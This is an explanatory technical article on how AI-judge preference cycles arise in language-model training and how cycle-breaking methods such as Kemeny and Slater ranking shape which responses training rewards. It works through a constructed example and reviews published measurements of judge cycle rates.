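# How the choice of cycle-breaking algorithm shapes what a trained model learns to value

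## What is a preference cycle, and why must training resolve it?

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then train it further so that its answers suit its users, and much of this training uses comparisons. A judge, either a person or another AI model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. People find this easier than scoring each response. Most can pick the better of two poems, even though few could defend giving a poem 6 out of 10 rather than 7.

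However, comparisons don't always produce a consistent ranking. A judge can prefer response A to response B, B to D, and D to A, which is called a preference cycle. Training usually needs a score for every response, and no set of scores can match every comparison in a cycle, so at least one comparison must be overridden. A cycle-breaking algorithm is a procedure for choosing which ones. There are several such algorithms, many of them borrowed from voting theory, and they can rank different responses first. Since training makes a model write more like its high-scoring responses, the choice of algorithm can affect what the model learns to value, where "value" means only the qualities that training makes more likely in its answers.

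### From comparisons to scores

The older route from comparisons to scores goes through a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, developers fit the reward model to their choices, and the language model then trains to produce responses that score well. The usual reward model, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

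P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j))))

A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%. If X leads Y by one point and Y leads Z by one point, X must lead Z by two. The formula allows upsets in single comparisons, but it cannot represent a cycle in which X usually beats Y, Y usually beats Z, and Z usually beats X.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the human judge with an AI model. The term comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which a model compared two responses using a principle from a written list. The method spread largely because it is cheap. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. At that price, a developer can have an AI model compare new responses during training and skip the separate reward model.

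The training method is then often group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, each response receives a score s(i), and the software converts the scores into advantages:

advantage(i) = (s(i) − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage's size. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a paper on the safe use of software tools by AI models, describes a small example in which the model writes four responses, an AI judge compares all six pairs, and a response earns one point for a win and half a point for a tie. When the comparisons agree on a ranking, the scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The paper uses comparisons because, if the judge only labelled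 each response as appropriate or inappropriate, all four would often get the same label, every advantage would then be zero, and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

Cycles matter because GRPO determines a response's advantage only by comparing it with the three or seven others that happen to be in its group.

### Tournaments and Condorcet winners

A verdict is the single outcome recorded for a pair of responses. If several people or models voted on the pair, the verdict is the majority's choice. A set of responses with one verdict for every pair is called a tournament, and it is usually drawn with an arrow from the winner of each pair to the loser. A tournament of n responses has n(n−1)/2 arrows, which is six for four responses and 28 for eight. A preference cycle is a path along the arrows that returns to its starting point.

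Real pipelines do not always collect a full tournament. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on a model from NVIDIA, describes training that compares all pairs of responses to each prompt. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), on another NVIDIA model, describes a judge that compares responses in a ring, each with the next and the last with the first, so N responses need only N comparisons. Ties also leave gaps, as in *Voting with the Graph*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), where a tie produces no arrow.

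Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that any tournament containing a cycle also contains a cycle of just three responses. In a longer cycle, if the third response beats the first, those two and the response between them form a cycle of three. If the first beats the third, dropping the second leaves a cycle that is one response shorter. Repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three, so checking every triple is enough to tell whether a full tournament contains a cycle.

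A response that beats every other response in the set is called a Condorcet winner. A set has at most one, and it can have one even if it contains a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which three beat one another in a cycle and the fourth beats all three, with 53%, 52% and 51% of the votes. The cycle leaves the order of the lower three unclear but doesn't affect first place. Cases are harder when the cycle includes the top responses, because then no response beats all the others.

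### Two sources of cycles

Some cycles come from a judge's inconsistent verdicts. An AI judge's verdict depends partly on chance and partly on things that should be irrelevant, such as which response comes first in the prompt. A single wrong verdict can create a cycle among responses that have a clear ranking. Liu, Zhang and colleagues, who found cycles in 5–9% of evaluations, treat them as a sign of random error in the judge's measurements. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) guards against the effect of response order by showing the judge every pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdict changes.

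Other cycles can arise even when no rater makes an error. Suppose that a third of all raters rank three responses X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Each rater is consistent, yet two thirds prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. This is the Condorcet paradox. Liu, Long and colleagues assume that every individual has a strict ranking, so their analysis includes only this kind of cycle.

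Preference cycles can also come from multiple criteria instead of multiple raters. Developers now often give an AI judge a rubric, a list of separate things to check in a response. If the response that does better on most of them wins the comparison, each criterion counts as a vote in a majority election. A cycle may also form without a vote. In Constitutional AI, the judge compares two responses under a principle drawn at random, so three comparisons may apply three different principles. Each verdict could be right under its own principle, and the three could still form a cycle.

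A cycle among three options can come from a judge's mistake or from three criteria that rank the options differently. An algorithm that sees only the pairwise preferences can't tell these cases apart, so it will treat them alike. A mistake leaves a true order to recover, but there may be none when the criteria conflict.

### The running example

Four responses to one prompt, A to D, will serve to compare the algorithms. The example is a construction for illustration and does not come from any experiment. Three criteria each give a complete and consistent ranking:

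| Criterion | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | A | B | C | D |
| Accuracy | B | C | D | A |
| Harmlessness | D | A | B | C |

A is the most helpful response but the least accurate. B is the most accurate and doesn't rank last on any criterion. C is worse than B on every criterion, so it is hard to think of a reason to prefer it to B. D is the least likely to do harm but also the least helpful.

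The response that is ahead on at least two of the three criteria wins the verdict. A therefore beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. Only B's win over C is unanimous, and the other five verdicts are two to one. No response is a Condorcet winner, since each of them loses at least once. The arrows contain three loops:

- A beats B, B beats D, D beats A
- A beats C, C beats D, D beats A
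- A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats A

How the verdicts are collected already matters here. If the ring of comparisons in *Nemotron 3 Nano* took the responses in alphabetical order, it would yield exactly the four verdicts of the longest loop. Every response would have one win and one loss, and the ring would leave out A's win over C and B's win over D.

### Why scores cannot keep a cycle

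Liu, Long and colleagues proved that no reward model can represent a preference cycle. By their definition, a reward "captures" the majority's preferences if, whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher score. The definition doesn't restrict the sizes of the gaps between scores or the formula that links scores to votes, so Bradley-Terry is just one special case. They showed that, for three or more responses and no tied votes, a reward that captures the preferences exists if and only if there is no cycle.

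To fit the first loop of the running example, a reward would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(D) and r(D) > r(A), which is impossible because r(A) would have to be greater than itself. A tournament without cycles is a ranking, in which the top response beats all the others, the next beats all but the first, and so on. Any rewards that decrease from the top of the ranking to the bottom will fit those preferences.

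It follows that any scores for A, B and D must contradict at least one verdict. There are three ways to contradict exactly one:

| Verdict given up | Resulting order | What training encourages most |
|---|---|---|
| D beats A | A, B, D | The helpful but inaccurate response |
| A beats B | B, D, A | The all-rounder |
| B beats D | D, A, B | The cautious and unhelpful response |

Two criteria support each of the three verdicts and one opposes it, so the votes on these three pairs give no reason to discard one verdict rather than another. A reason has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from how the three responses fared against C or from a rule inside the algorithm. Giving all three responses equal scores would capture none of the verdicts, and in a group of only these three responses it would reduce every advantage to zero.

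A pipeline without an explicit cycle-breaking step still has to resolve cycles. If a developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to the loop of A, B and D, with one verdict per pair, the best fit gives all three the same score. Fitting the model can therefore break the cycle with a three-way tie without anyone choosing or noticing that outcome.

The theorem assumes that each response must get a score. A developer can keep the cycle by training directly on the pairwise preferences, as in Nash learning from human feedback, where two models compete for the judge's preference. A pipeline that scores responses, or even just ranks them, must break every cycle in the preferences.

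### Three places where pipelines break cycles

Cycle-breaking affects training most directly in reinforcement learning, when a group of responses is scored. In the pipeline of Liu, Zhang and colleagues, the model writes a group of responses, an AI judge compares every pair, and the software records the verdicts as arrows between responses. It then looks for an order that conflicts with few of the verdicts, discards those that conflict, and scores each response by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. Those scores go into the advantage formula. Low scores matter as well as high ones, because training makes low-scoring responses less likely and high-scoring responses more likely. The procedure runs for every prompt in every batch, so a small but consistent bias towards one kind of response can influence training many times. Pairwise judging is also common at other laboratories, and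 Liu, Zhang and colleagues list Kimi K2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 among the models whose developers rely on it.

Developers can also break cycles earlier, when they clean a stored dataset of preferences. Yu and colleagues collected responses from a range of language models to the same questions and had an AI judge compare them. Within each question, they looked for clusters of responses tangled in cycles, where every member can reach every other by following the arrows. They discarded the verdicts inside each cluster, ranked its members by number of wins, and kept only the original comparisons that agreed with the new order. About 80% of the data remained. The algorithm here determines which comparisons a later model sees, rather than giving responses scores for training. The later model was itself a judge, so any bias from the cleaning would reach an assistant only if someone trained one on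 that judge's verdicts.

The last place where training must resolve a cycle is the choice of a single response to imitate. Lambert describes the general practice, called rejection sampling, in which the model writes many responses to a prompt, often 10 to 30 or more, a reward model scores them, and the model then trains to reproduce the best. *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with several AI judges. It adds their preferences together into one graph, removes arrows until no cycle is left, and ranks the responses. The top response becomes the training example and the rest are discarded, so a loop among lower-ranked responses usually makes no difference. In the running example, where the loop runs through A, B and D, the model would learn to copy one of the three, and its training data would not show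 that the contest was close.

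## How often do cycles occur, and are they mistakes?

Published cycle rates for AI judges range from under 2% to almost 68%. Much of that range comes from what the researchers counted. Some counted groups of responses that contain a cycle, others counted cyclic triples, and one team counted individual responses. The judges also differ in quality.

### Groups, triples and single responses

The measurements closest to training conditions come from Liu, Zhang and colleagues. They used RewardBench 2, a benchmark that supplies four responses to each prompt, one marked as the best and three as worse. GPT-5.2 produced a cycle in 5.0% of these groups and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 8.2%. In 2024, Hu and colleagues found cycles far more often, but in groups of ten responses. GPT-4o produced them in 64% of groups for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in 38% of groups for MATH, a set of mathematics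 problems. Larger groups have more chances to contain a cycle, because any three responses can form one, and a group of four contains four triples while a group of ten contains 120. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) used eight summaries of each document, which make 56 triples, and found at least one cycle in 33–50% of the documents, depending on the judge.

Measuring the share of triples that are cyclic removes the effect of group size. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two older OpenAI models compare answers from three language models at a time. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0–8.5% of triples were cyclic, and the rate was highest when the three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21–23% whichever models were competing, close to the 25% that coin flips would give. Newer judges aren't always more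 consistent. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violation rates of 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, compared with 4.7% for the older GPT-4o.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports the lowest rates, but it looks for cycles only among verdicts that stayed the same when a judge compared the two summaries in both orders. At most 1.7% of the remaining triples were cyclic, and four of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout had no cycles. However, the filter left one combination with only 117 of its 800 triples, and finding no cycles among 117 is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.

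The highest figure, 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, comes from Yu and colleagues, who counted individual responses. They counted a response as non-transitive if it belonged to one of the looped clusters that their data cleaning is designed to find. Their graph shows a verdict that changes with the order of the responses as a tie, with an arrow in each direction, which makes these clusters easy to form. Suppose the judge reliably prefers X to Y, but its verdicts on Z against either of them depend on the order. The arrows then lead from X to Y, Y to Z and Z back to X, so all three responses count as non-transitive, even though the judge never reliably preferred Y to Z or Z to X. The 67.96% therefore includes responses linked by order-dependent verdicts as well as those in cycles of consistent preferences.

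Cycle rates of a few percent are harmless for some purposes. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the prompts, no cycles remained among the 20 models they were ranking. But the sizes of the wins were still inconsistent, which affected leaderboards that rank models by their win rate against one fixed baseline. When the team used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking. Averaging helps training less, because GRPO scores each prompt's group separately, and an algorithm has already broken every cycle by the time the effects of different prompts combine.

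### How many errors would produce these rates?

A simple model of errors makes some of the figures comparable. Suppose that three responses have a true order, X above Y above Z, and that each verdict is wrong with probability q, independently of the others. A cycle can arise in two ways. Either the verdict on X and Z is wrong and the other two are right, or the verdict on X and Z is right and the other two are wrong. The probabilities add up neatly:

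P(cyclic triple) = q(1−q)² + q²(1−q) = q(1−q)

A group of four has four triples, so it contains 4q(1−q) cyclic triples on average. It can never contain more than two, so the share of groups with a cycle must lie between 2q(1−q) and 4q(1−q). For the exact share, one can add up the probabilities of the 24 possible rankings, sorted by how many wrong verdicts each requires:

P(no cycle among four) = (1−q)⁶ + 3q(1−q)⁵ + 5q²(1−q)⁴ + 6q³(1−q)³ + 5q⁴(1−q)² + 3q⁵(1−q) + q⁶

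Ranking a group of four by pairs takes six comparisons, so there are six possible single errors. Three of them involve neighbours in the true order. Such an error swaps the two neighbours, which gives a wrong ranking but no cycle. Checking for cycles therefore misses half of the possible single errors.

The same sum for larger groups shows how strongly the rate depends on their size:

| Chance that a verdict is wrong | Cyclic triples | Groups of 4 with a cycle | Groups of 8 | Groups of 10 |
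|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 2.2% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| 14.3% | 12% | 34% | 95% | over 99% |
| 50% (coin flips) | 25% | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |

A judge with the same small error rate could thus produce cycles in 7% of groups in one study and 57% in another. Under this model, GPT-4o's 64% cycle rate on programming problems corresponds to an error rate of 2.8%, DeepSeek-V3.2's 8.2% corresponds to 2.9%, and GPT-5.2's error rate is 1.7%. The tasks differed, so these error rates can't be used to rank the judges, but they show that most of the apparent gap between 64% and 5% comes from group size.

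Liu, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the judge in their main training runs. With the prompt from those runs, it was right in 85.7% of comparisons between the best response and a worse one, and 6.7% of its groups contained a cycle. If the other 14.3% were independent random errors, the model would give an average of 0.49 cyclic triples per group and a cycle in 34% of groups. The observed rate is about a fifth of that. Under the model, it corresponds to an error rate of about 2.3%, and bounds that don't rely on the exact formula put the error rate between 1.7% and 3.5%.

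The most likely explanation is that most of this judge's errors are consistent with one another. A judge that always preferred the longer response would often be wrong but would never produce a cycle, because length puts the responses in a consistent order. A cycle-breaking algorithm would have nothing to correct, and training would reward length. If most of a judge's errors are consistent in this way, even an ideal algorithm could remove only a small part of them.

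This calculation makes several simplifications. The benchmark identifies the best response but doesn't rank the other three, so the accuracy figure covers only half of the pairs. About 8% of comparisons ended in ties, which would leave roughly a fifth of triples with an arrow missing and lower the expected number of cyclic triples from 0.49 to 0.38. Some of the 14.3% counted as errors may be ties, because the paper's pseudocode counts a judgment as correct only when the judge picks the right winner. If ties account for as much of the 14.3% as they could, the error rate among decided pairs falls to about 7%. Independent errors at that rate would still put a cycle in about 19% of full groups, nearly three times the observed figure.

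The assumption of equal error rates is harder to defend, because a judge probably makes more random errors on close pairs than on easy ones. Errors between items ranked next to each other produce few cycles, so part of the gap between 34% and 6.7% could come from these random errors rather than from a consistent bias. In either case, the cycle rate is a poor measure of how often a judge is wrong.

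### The case for treating cycles as noise

Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that the errors behind cycles are mostly random and that the pattern of cycles helps to locate them. They assume that the responses have a hidden true ranking and that each verdict matches it with probability p, which is above one half. If a wrong verdict puts the worst response above the best, each response in between completes a cycle when the verdicts comparing it with those two are both right, which happens with probability p². A correct verdict can be part of a cycle only if some other verdict is wrong. For errors that span most of the ranking, a wrong verdict therefore appears in roughly p/(1−p) times as many cycles as a correct one, or four times as many when p is 0.8.

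Their simulations support this. With 8 to 12 responses, about 85% of the verdicts that their algorithm discarded were errors, compared with 20% of all verdicts. But random errors were the only source of cycles in the simulations, so the result shows that the algorithm filters errors well if the noise explanation is right, without testing that explanation. The advantage also shrinks in smaller groups. Errors made up 92% of discarded verdicts with 12 responses and 76% with eight, the largest group size the paper describes as typical for training.

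The effect of response order is better evidence of noise. Xu and colleagues found that cycles became more common as GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts depended more on which response came first. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, order affected at least one verdict in over 96% of triples. For GPT-4-Turbo, judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results gave 17–44% fewer cycles than picking an order at random. A preference for whichever answer came first isn't a value worth keeping, so it is safe to treat cycles that disappear when the order is balanced as errors.

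GPT-4-Turbo still produced some cycles in triples where none of its three verdicts depended on the order of the responses. Xu and colleagues suggest that a judge may apply different criteria to different pairs when the responses are close in quality. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* found very few cycles of this kind, but its filter probably removes close comparisons most often, and criteria would be most likely to conflict in those comparisons.

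Liu, Zhang and colleagues concede in an appendix that real cycles can arise when responses excel on different dimensions, such as accuracy and creativity. If such cycles are common, they write, their method may discard valid preferences.

One of their own experiments shows how difficult it is to tell whether cycles come from noise or from real conflicts between criteria. They gave Qwen3-32B two prompts with the same four criteria in the same order of priority. The first told the judge to look for a clear winner, and the second told it to declare a tie when in doubt. The share of groups with a cycle was 5.7% with the first prompt and 2.3% with the second. The second prompt may have removed guesses, trade-offs or both. Uncertain verdicts would be the most likely to be random, but the prompt also asked for a tie when both responses were "reasonable but focus on different aspects", and in those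 comparisons a conflict between criteria could produce a real cycle. Xu and colleagues saw more cycles when they let the judge declare ties, so the effect of allowing ties isn't settled either.

### The case for real cycles

Conflicting criteria could account for the observed rates even if no judgment were mistaken. If three criteria each ranked three responses at random, and the majority decided each pair, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) would form a cycle, which is within the range that Xu and colleagues measured for GPT-4-Turbo. In groups of four, the same assumption would produce cycles in 11–22% of cases, more than Liu, Zhang and colleagues observed. Real criteria often agree, as when a factual error makes a response both less accurate and less helpful, so they should produce fewer cycles than random rankings would. Still, a rate of 5–8% is not by itself evidence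 that cycles come from noise rather than conflicting criteria.

Liu, Long and colleagues prove a more general result about groups of human raters. In their model, each rater's ranking comes from a kind of lottery. Each response has a positive weight. The rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. If there are at least three raters and the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of a cycle among n responses satisfies

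P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the number of raters and on the bounds. Cycles therefore become almost certain as the number of responses grows, even though every rater is perfectly consistent. When all the weights are equal, so that every ranking is equally likely, the same constants work for any number of raters.

It is less clear how much this tells us about training. The theorem doesn't give values for the constants, so it can't predict how often cycles occur in groups of four or eight responses. It also counts a cycle anywhere in the group, including one among responses nobody would choose. In a simulation with three responses, about 6% of the possible ways to divide raters among the six rankings led to a cycle. Neither result shows that disagreement between raters caused the cycles researchers have measured.

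More direct evidence comes from asking models the same questions many times. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open-weight models pairs of items in both orders and with four wordings. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and the person whom a runaway car should hit. If a single ranking with evenly spread noise explained the answers, and X ranked above Y and Y above Z, then X should beat Z at least as often as X beats Y and as Y beats Z. The answers violated this rule more than chance would allow, even when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the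 athlete.

That example is a true cycle, but preferences can also fail the test without one. Win rates of 70% for X over Y, 70% for Y over Z and 60% for X over Z would fail it, even though they consistently rank X above Y and Y above Z. Noise that is stronger for some items than for others could also cause a failure. The authors' explanation has more direct support from prediction tests, in which a model that mixes several internally consistent rankings often predicted unseen comparisons better than a single ranking did. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) similarly found that language models' choices between moral violations often fit no single scale. None of these tasks involved judging responses for training, so the results show that models can have several conflicting standards, but not how often this matters when they act as judges.

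There is less evidence about people. Chawla and colleagues applied their method to human answers about the runaway car and found three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, gave priority to children and pregnant women, and the second, with 26%, gave priority to doctors and executives. Yu and colleagues cite a finding that human annotators agree with one another only 65.7% of the time on open-ended tasks. The Condorcet paradox requires stable disagreement of this sort, but neither result shows how often majority verdicts on AI responses form a cycle.

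Some researchers have instead built reward models that can represent cycles, to see whether they fit the data better. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second term to the usual difference between two scores. This term depends on both responses together, so the model can favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. When built on a small language model, the best version scored 57.63% on RewardBench 2, compared with 55.93% for a Bradley-Terry model built on the same one. With a larger language model, the scores were 70.95% and 70.10%.

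These gains are weak evidence for real cycles. The benchmark measures how well a model picks out responses already marked as correct, which a plain ranking can do. The authors acknowledge that the added term may also have picked up some ordinary ranking information. An earlier model that relied only on a term of this kind did slightly worse than Bradley-Terry in three of its four versions. The one experiment with explicit cycles shows that the model can learn a cycle when there is one, but the researchers had constructed the preferences it used.

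### Telling them apart

The most useful test of whether a cycle is a mistake is to run the judge again on the same three responses. If the cycle came from a rare random error, the new verdicts should usually form a ranking. Even if the responses were indistinguishable and every verdict were a coin flip, a cycle would appear only a quarter of the time, and half of those cycles would run in the opposite direction. A cycle that keeps coming back in the same direction is not random noise. Each repeat has to vary the order of the responses and the wording of the prompt, because a judge set to give its most likely answer will mostly repeat itself on an identical prompt. For future work, Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for the same kind of cycle across many prompts and comparing several judges.

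A recurring cycle can still be a mistake. DeepSeek-R1 14B, one of the models Chawla and colleagues tested, gave inconsistent answers about Denver's population. Two of the rankings they inferred from its answers, with a combined weight of 41%, placed Denver third among the 50 cities, almost level with New York. The dominant ranking placed it 41st. Triples that included Denver broke the consistency rule 13.8% of the time, against 5.7% overall. City populations have a correct order, so this inconsistency was a persistent error rather than a conflict of values, and repeating the questions would have reproduced it.

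To distinguish persistent confusion from a real conflict, a developer has to look at the criteria one at a time. The developer can ask the judge which response is more helpful, which is more accurate, and which is less likely to do harm, then check whether the verdicts on each criterion form a ranking. In the running example all three sets would, and cycles would appear only when the majority rule combined them. If the verdicts on accuracy alone formed a cycle, the cause would be the judge's confusion.

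## What does Kemeny's method favour?

Kemeny's method chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. It favours the response at the head of a long chain of wins and overrides isolated results that conflict with the chain. In the running example, it ranks A first and D last, even though D beat A.

### Votes, verdicts and feedback arc sets

For any order π of the responses, the method counts

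K(π) = sum of N(j, i) over every pair in which π places i above j

where N(j, i) is the number of votes that preferred j to i. The order with the lowest count is the Kemeny order. If each voter has ranked all the responses, K(π) is also the number of pairs on which π disagrees with a voter, added up over the voters.

*Computing Slater Rankings Using Similarities Among Candidates* (Conitzer, 2005) defines the Slater order as the ranking that is inconsistent with the fewest pairwise outcomes. It uses only the winner of each pair, not the vote counts, so a narrow majority counts the same as a unanimous vote.

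Finding the Slater order is the same problem as finding a minimum feedback arc set, the smallest set of verdicts whose removal leaves no cycle. Suppose the responses are listed in a column, with an arrow from winner to loser for each verdict. The upward arrows are the verdicts that contradict the order. Every cycle includes at least one upward arrow, so deleting them all breaks every cycle. Conversely, once enough arrows have been deleted to break every cycle, the responses can be reordered so that all the remaining arrows point down. The Kemeny order solves a weighted version of the problem. It minimises the total margin of the overridden verdicts, where a 2–1 verdict has a margin of one vote and a 3–0 verdict has a margin of three.

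The distinction between the Kemeny and Slater orders is easy to miss in work on AI feedback. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe their method as approximating the Kemeny order, but they record only one verdict for each pair. In that case the two orders coincide, so the name isn't wrong, but they are approximating the Slater order. They use a fast greedy procedure that isn't guaranteed to find the best order.

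### The running example

Any order of A, B, C and D must contradict at least five of the 18 votes, because each of the five 2–1 verdicts has one vote on the losing side. Every 2–1 verdict that the order overrides adds one more vote, and overriding B's unanimous win over C would add three. D's win over A is the only verdict that appears in all three loops, so it is the only one whose removal breaks them all. Overriding it gives the order A, B, C, D, which contradicts six votes. Every other order contradicts at least seven. The table compares it with three of the five orders that contradict exactly seven:

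| Order | Contradicts helpfulness | Contradicts accuracy | Contradicts harmlessness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B, C, D, A | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| D, A, B, C | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| B, D, A, C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The Kemeny order is the same as the helpfulness ranking, so for this prompt, training would order the responses as if helpfulness were the only criterion. The method doesn't favour helpfulness as such, since it uses only the votes. It returns the helpfulness ranking because that ranking differs from each of the other two on three pairs, while the accuracy and harmlessness rankings differ from each other on four. If the helpfulness and harmlessness labels were swapped, the method would return the harmlessness ranking.

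D is last despite beating A, because A beat B, B beat C, and both B and C beat D. In every Kemeny order, each response beat the one directly below it. If it had lost, swapping the two would contradict fewer votes and leave every other pair unchanged. The method therefore overrides verdicts only between responses that are not adjacent in the order. The first-placed response must also have won at least half of its comparisons, because otherwise moving it to the bottom would contradict fewer votes. In a group of eight, this means at least four wins out of seven.

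The software must still turn the order into rewards. If it discards D's win over A and scores each response by its remaining wins minus losses, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues do, the scores are 2, 1, −1 and −2. The advantages are then about 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Training would discourage D, the least harmful response, as strongly as it encouraged A, the least accurate.

The Kemeny and Slater orders agree here, but they can differ when the votes are less even. Suppose the judge compares each pair nine times. D beats A 9–0, B beats C 9–0, B and C both beat D 8–1, and A beats B and C by only 5–4. All six verdicts are the same as before, so the Slater order is still A, B, C, D. But that order now contradicts 19 of the 54 votes, while B, C, D, A contradicts only 12, so A moves from first to last in the Kemeny order. A pipeline that stores only the winner of each pair can't detect this difference.

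### The statistical case

The main argument for Kemeny's method treats votes as noisy measurements. The Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician behind the Condorcet paradox, supposed that there is a true ranking and that voters sometimes make mistakes. In the simplest version, each vote on a pair is right with the same probability p, above one half, and errors are independent. If π is the true order and there are M votes in total, the probability of seeing those votes is

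P(votes | π) = p^(M − K(π)) · (1 − p)^K(π)

Each additional vote that a ranking contradicts multiplies the probability of the observed votes by (1 − p)/p, which is less than one. The ranking that contradicts the fewest votes is therefore the maximum-likelihood ranking. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, credits Condorcet with proposing this rule and calls it statistically correct.

The same conclusion holds under the Mallows model, in which each voter supplies a complete ranking and the probability of a ranking falls by a constant factor for every pair it orders differently from the true ranking. Liu, Zhang and colleagues cite this model to justify their approach. Condorcet's version suits their data better, because their judge decides each pair separately and can therefore produce a cycle, which a voter's complete ranking cannot contain.

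How strongly the votes support the winning order depends on p. In the running example, if the three criteria are treated as noisy measurements with p = 0.8 and all 24 orders were equally likely to begin with, the order A, B, C, D has a 38% chance of being the true one. It is four times as likely as any order that contradicts seven votes. A has a 51% chance of being the best response, compared with 36% for B.

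With noisier votes, the most likely ranking can start with a response that is not the most likely to be best. At p = 0.6, A, B, C, D is still the most likely order, but A has only a 31% chance of being the best response, while B has 38%. This is because many fairly likely orders start with B, and together they have a higher total probability than the few that start with A. B overtakes A when p falls below about 0.72. Young notes that Borda's rule, which counts single votes won, sometimes gives a better estimate of the best alternative. This matters for training because the top response is encouraged most, and in rejection sampling it is the only one the model learns to copy.

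The assumption of equal error rates also matters. If some verdicts are more reliable than others, the maximum-likelihood order minimises the total weight of the verdicts it overrides, where a verdict that is right with probability p has weight log(p/(1 − p)). A 95% reliable verdict has about the same weight as seven that are 60% reliable. The Slater order weights all verdicts equally, so it can override one reliable verdict to keep two that are barely more reliable than guesses.

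A more serious problem is that Kemeny's method would preserve any consistent bias in the judge, such as a preference for longer answers. At the random error rate of about 2.3% estimated for Qwen3-32B, each additional verdict that an order contradicts makes that order about 42 times less likely. The verdicts are therefore strong evidence of the judge's underlying ranking, but that ranking would include the bias. When criteria conflict, there may also be no true order to estimate.

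### The axiomatic case

A second argument for Kemeny's method doesn't need a true ranking. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, set out three conditions for turning votes into a ranking and prove that only Kemeny's method meets all of them:

- **Neutrality:** the method treats all the alternatives alike, whatever their names.
- **Condorcet condition:** an alternative never appears directly below one that it beats, and if two neighbours are tied, both ways of ordering them are equally good.
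- **Consistency:** if two separate groups of voters arrive at the same ranking, combining their votes gives that ranking again. If each group has several tied rankings, the combined result is exactly the rankings they share.

Voting theorists had long found it hard to combine consistency with always choosing a Condorcet winner when there is one. Borda's rule is consistent but can fail to choose the Condorcet winner, while many methods that do choose it can change their result when groups that had agreed on it are merged.

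The consistency applies to whole rankings, not to first place. Suppose ten raters rank three responses. Four choose X > Y > Z, three choose Y > Z > X and three choose Z > X > Y, so their Kemeny order is X > Y > Z. In a second group, three raters choose X > Z > Y and two choose Z > Y > X, so their Kemeny order is X > Z > Y. Both groups put X first, but when all 15 vote together, Z beats both X and Y by 8–7 and takes first place. Young and Levenglick prove that no method that always picks a Condorcet winner can avoid such reversals. A developer who uses Kemeny's method only to pick one response to imitate therefore loses the advantage of consistency.

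The argument also doesn't apply to the Slater order, which satisfies neutrality and the Condorcet condition and so, by the theorem, must fail consistency. A pipeline that collects several votes per pair but keeps only the majority verdict loses the consistency that Kemeny's method would have provided.

The three conditions also don't require the losses to be shared fairly between criteria. Young and Levenglick recount that Kemeny proposed two rules and left open which was better. The median minimises the total distance to the voters' rankings and is the method described here. The mean minimises the sum of the squared distances, so it penalises an order that disagrees heavily with any one voter. In the running example, the squared distances for A, B, C, D add up to 0 + 9 + 9 = 18, and those for B, D, A, C add up to 9 + 4 + 4 = 17, the lowest of all 24 orders. Squaring the distances puts B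 first and moves D from last place to second. Young and Levenglick prefer the median because the mean can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. That is a good reason when a Condorcet winner exists, but this example doesn't have one.

### Ties and near-copies

Several orders can tie for the fewest contradictions. In a cycle of three responses with equal margins, three orders tie, and the software has to pick one by an arbitrary rule. If it keeps the first order it finds, the result may depend on how it numbered the responses. Averaging the tied orders would avoid this, but all three responses would then get the same score.

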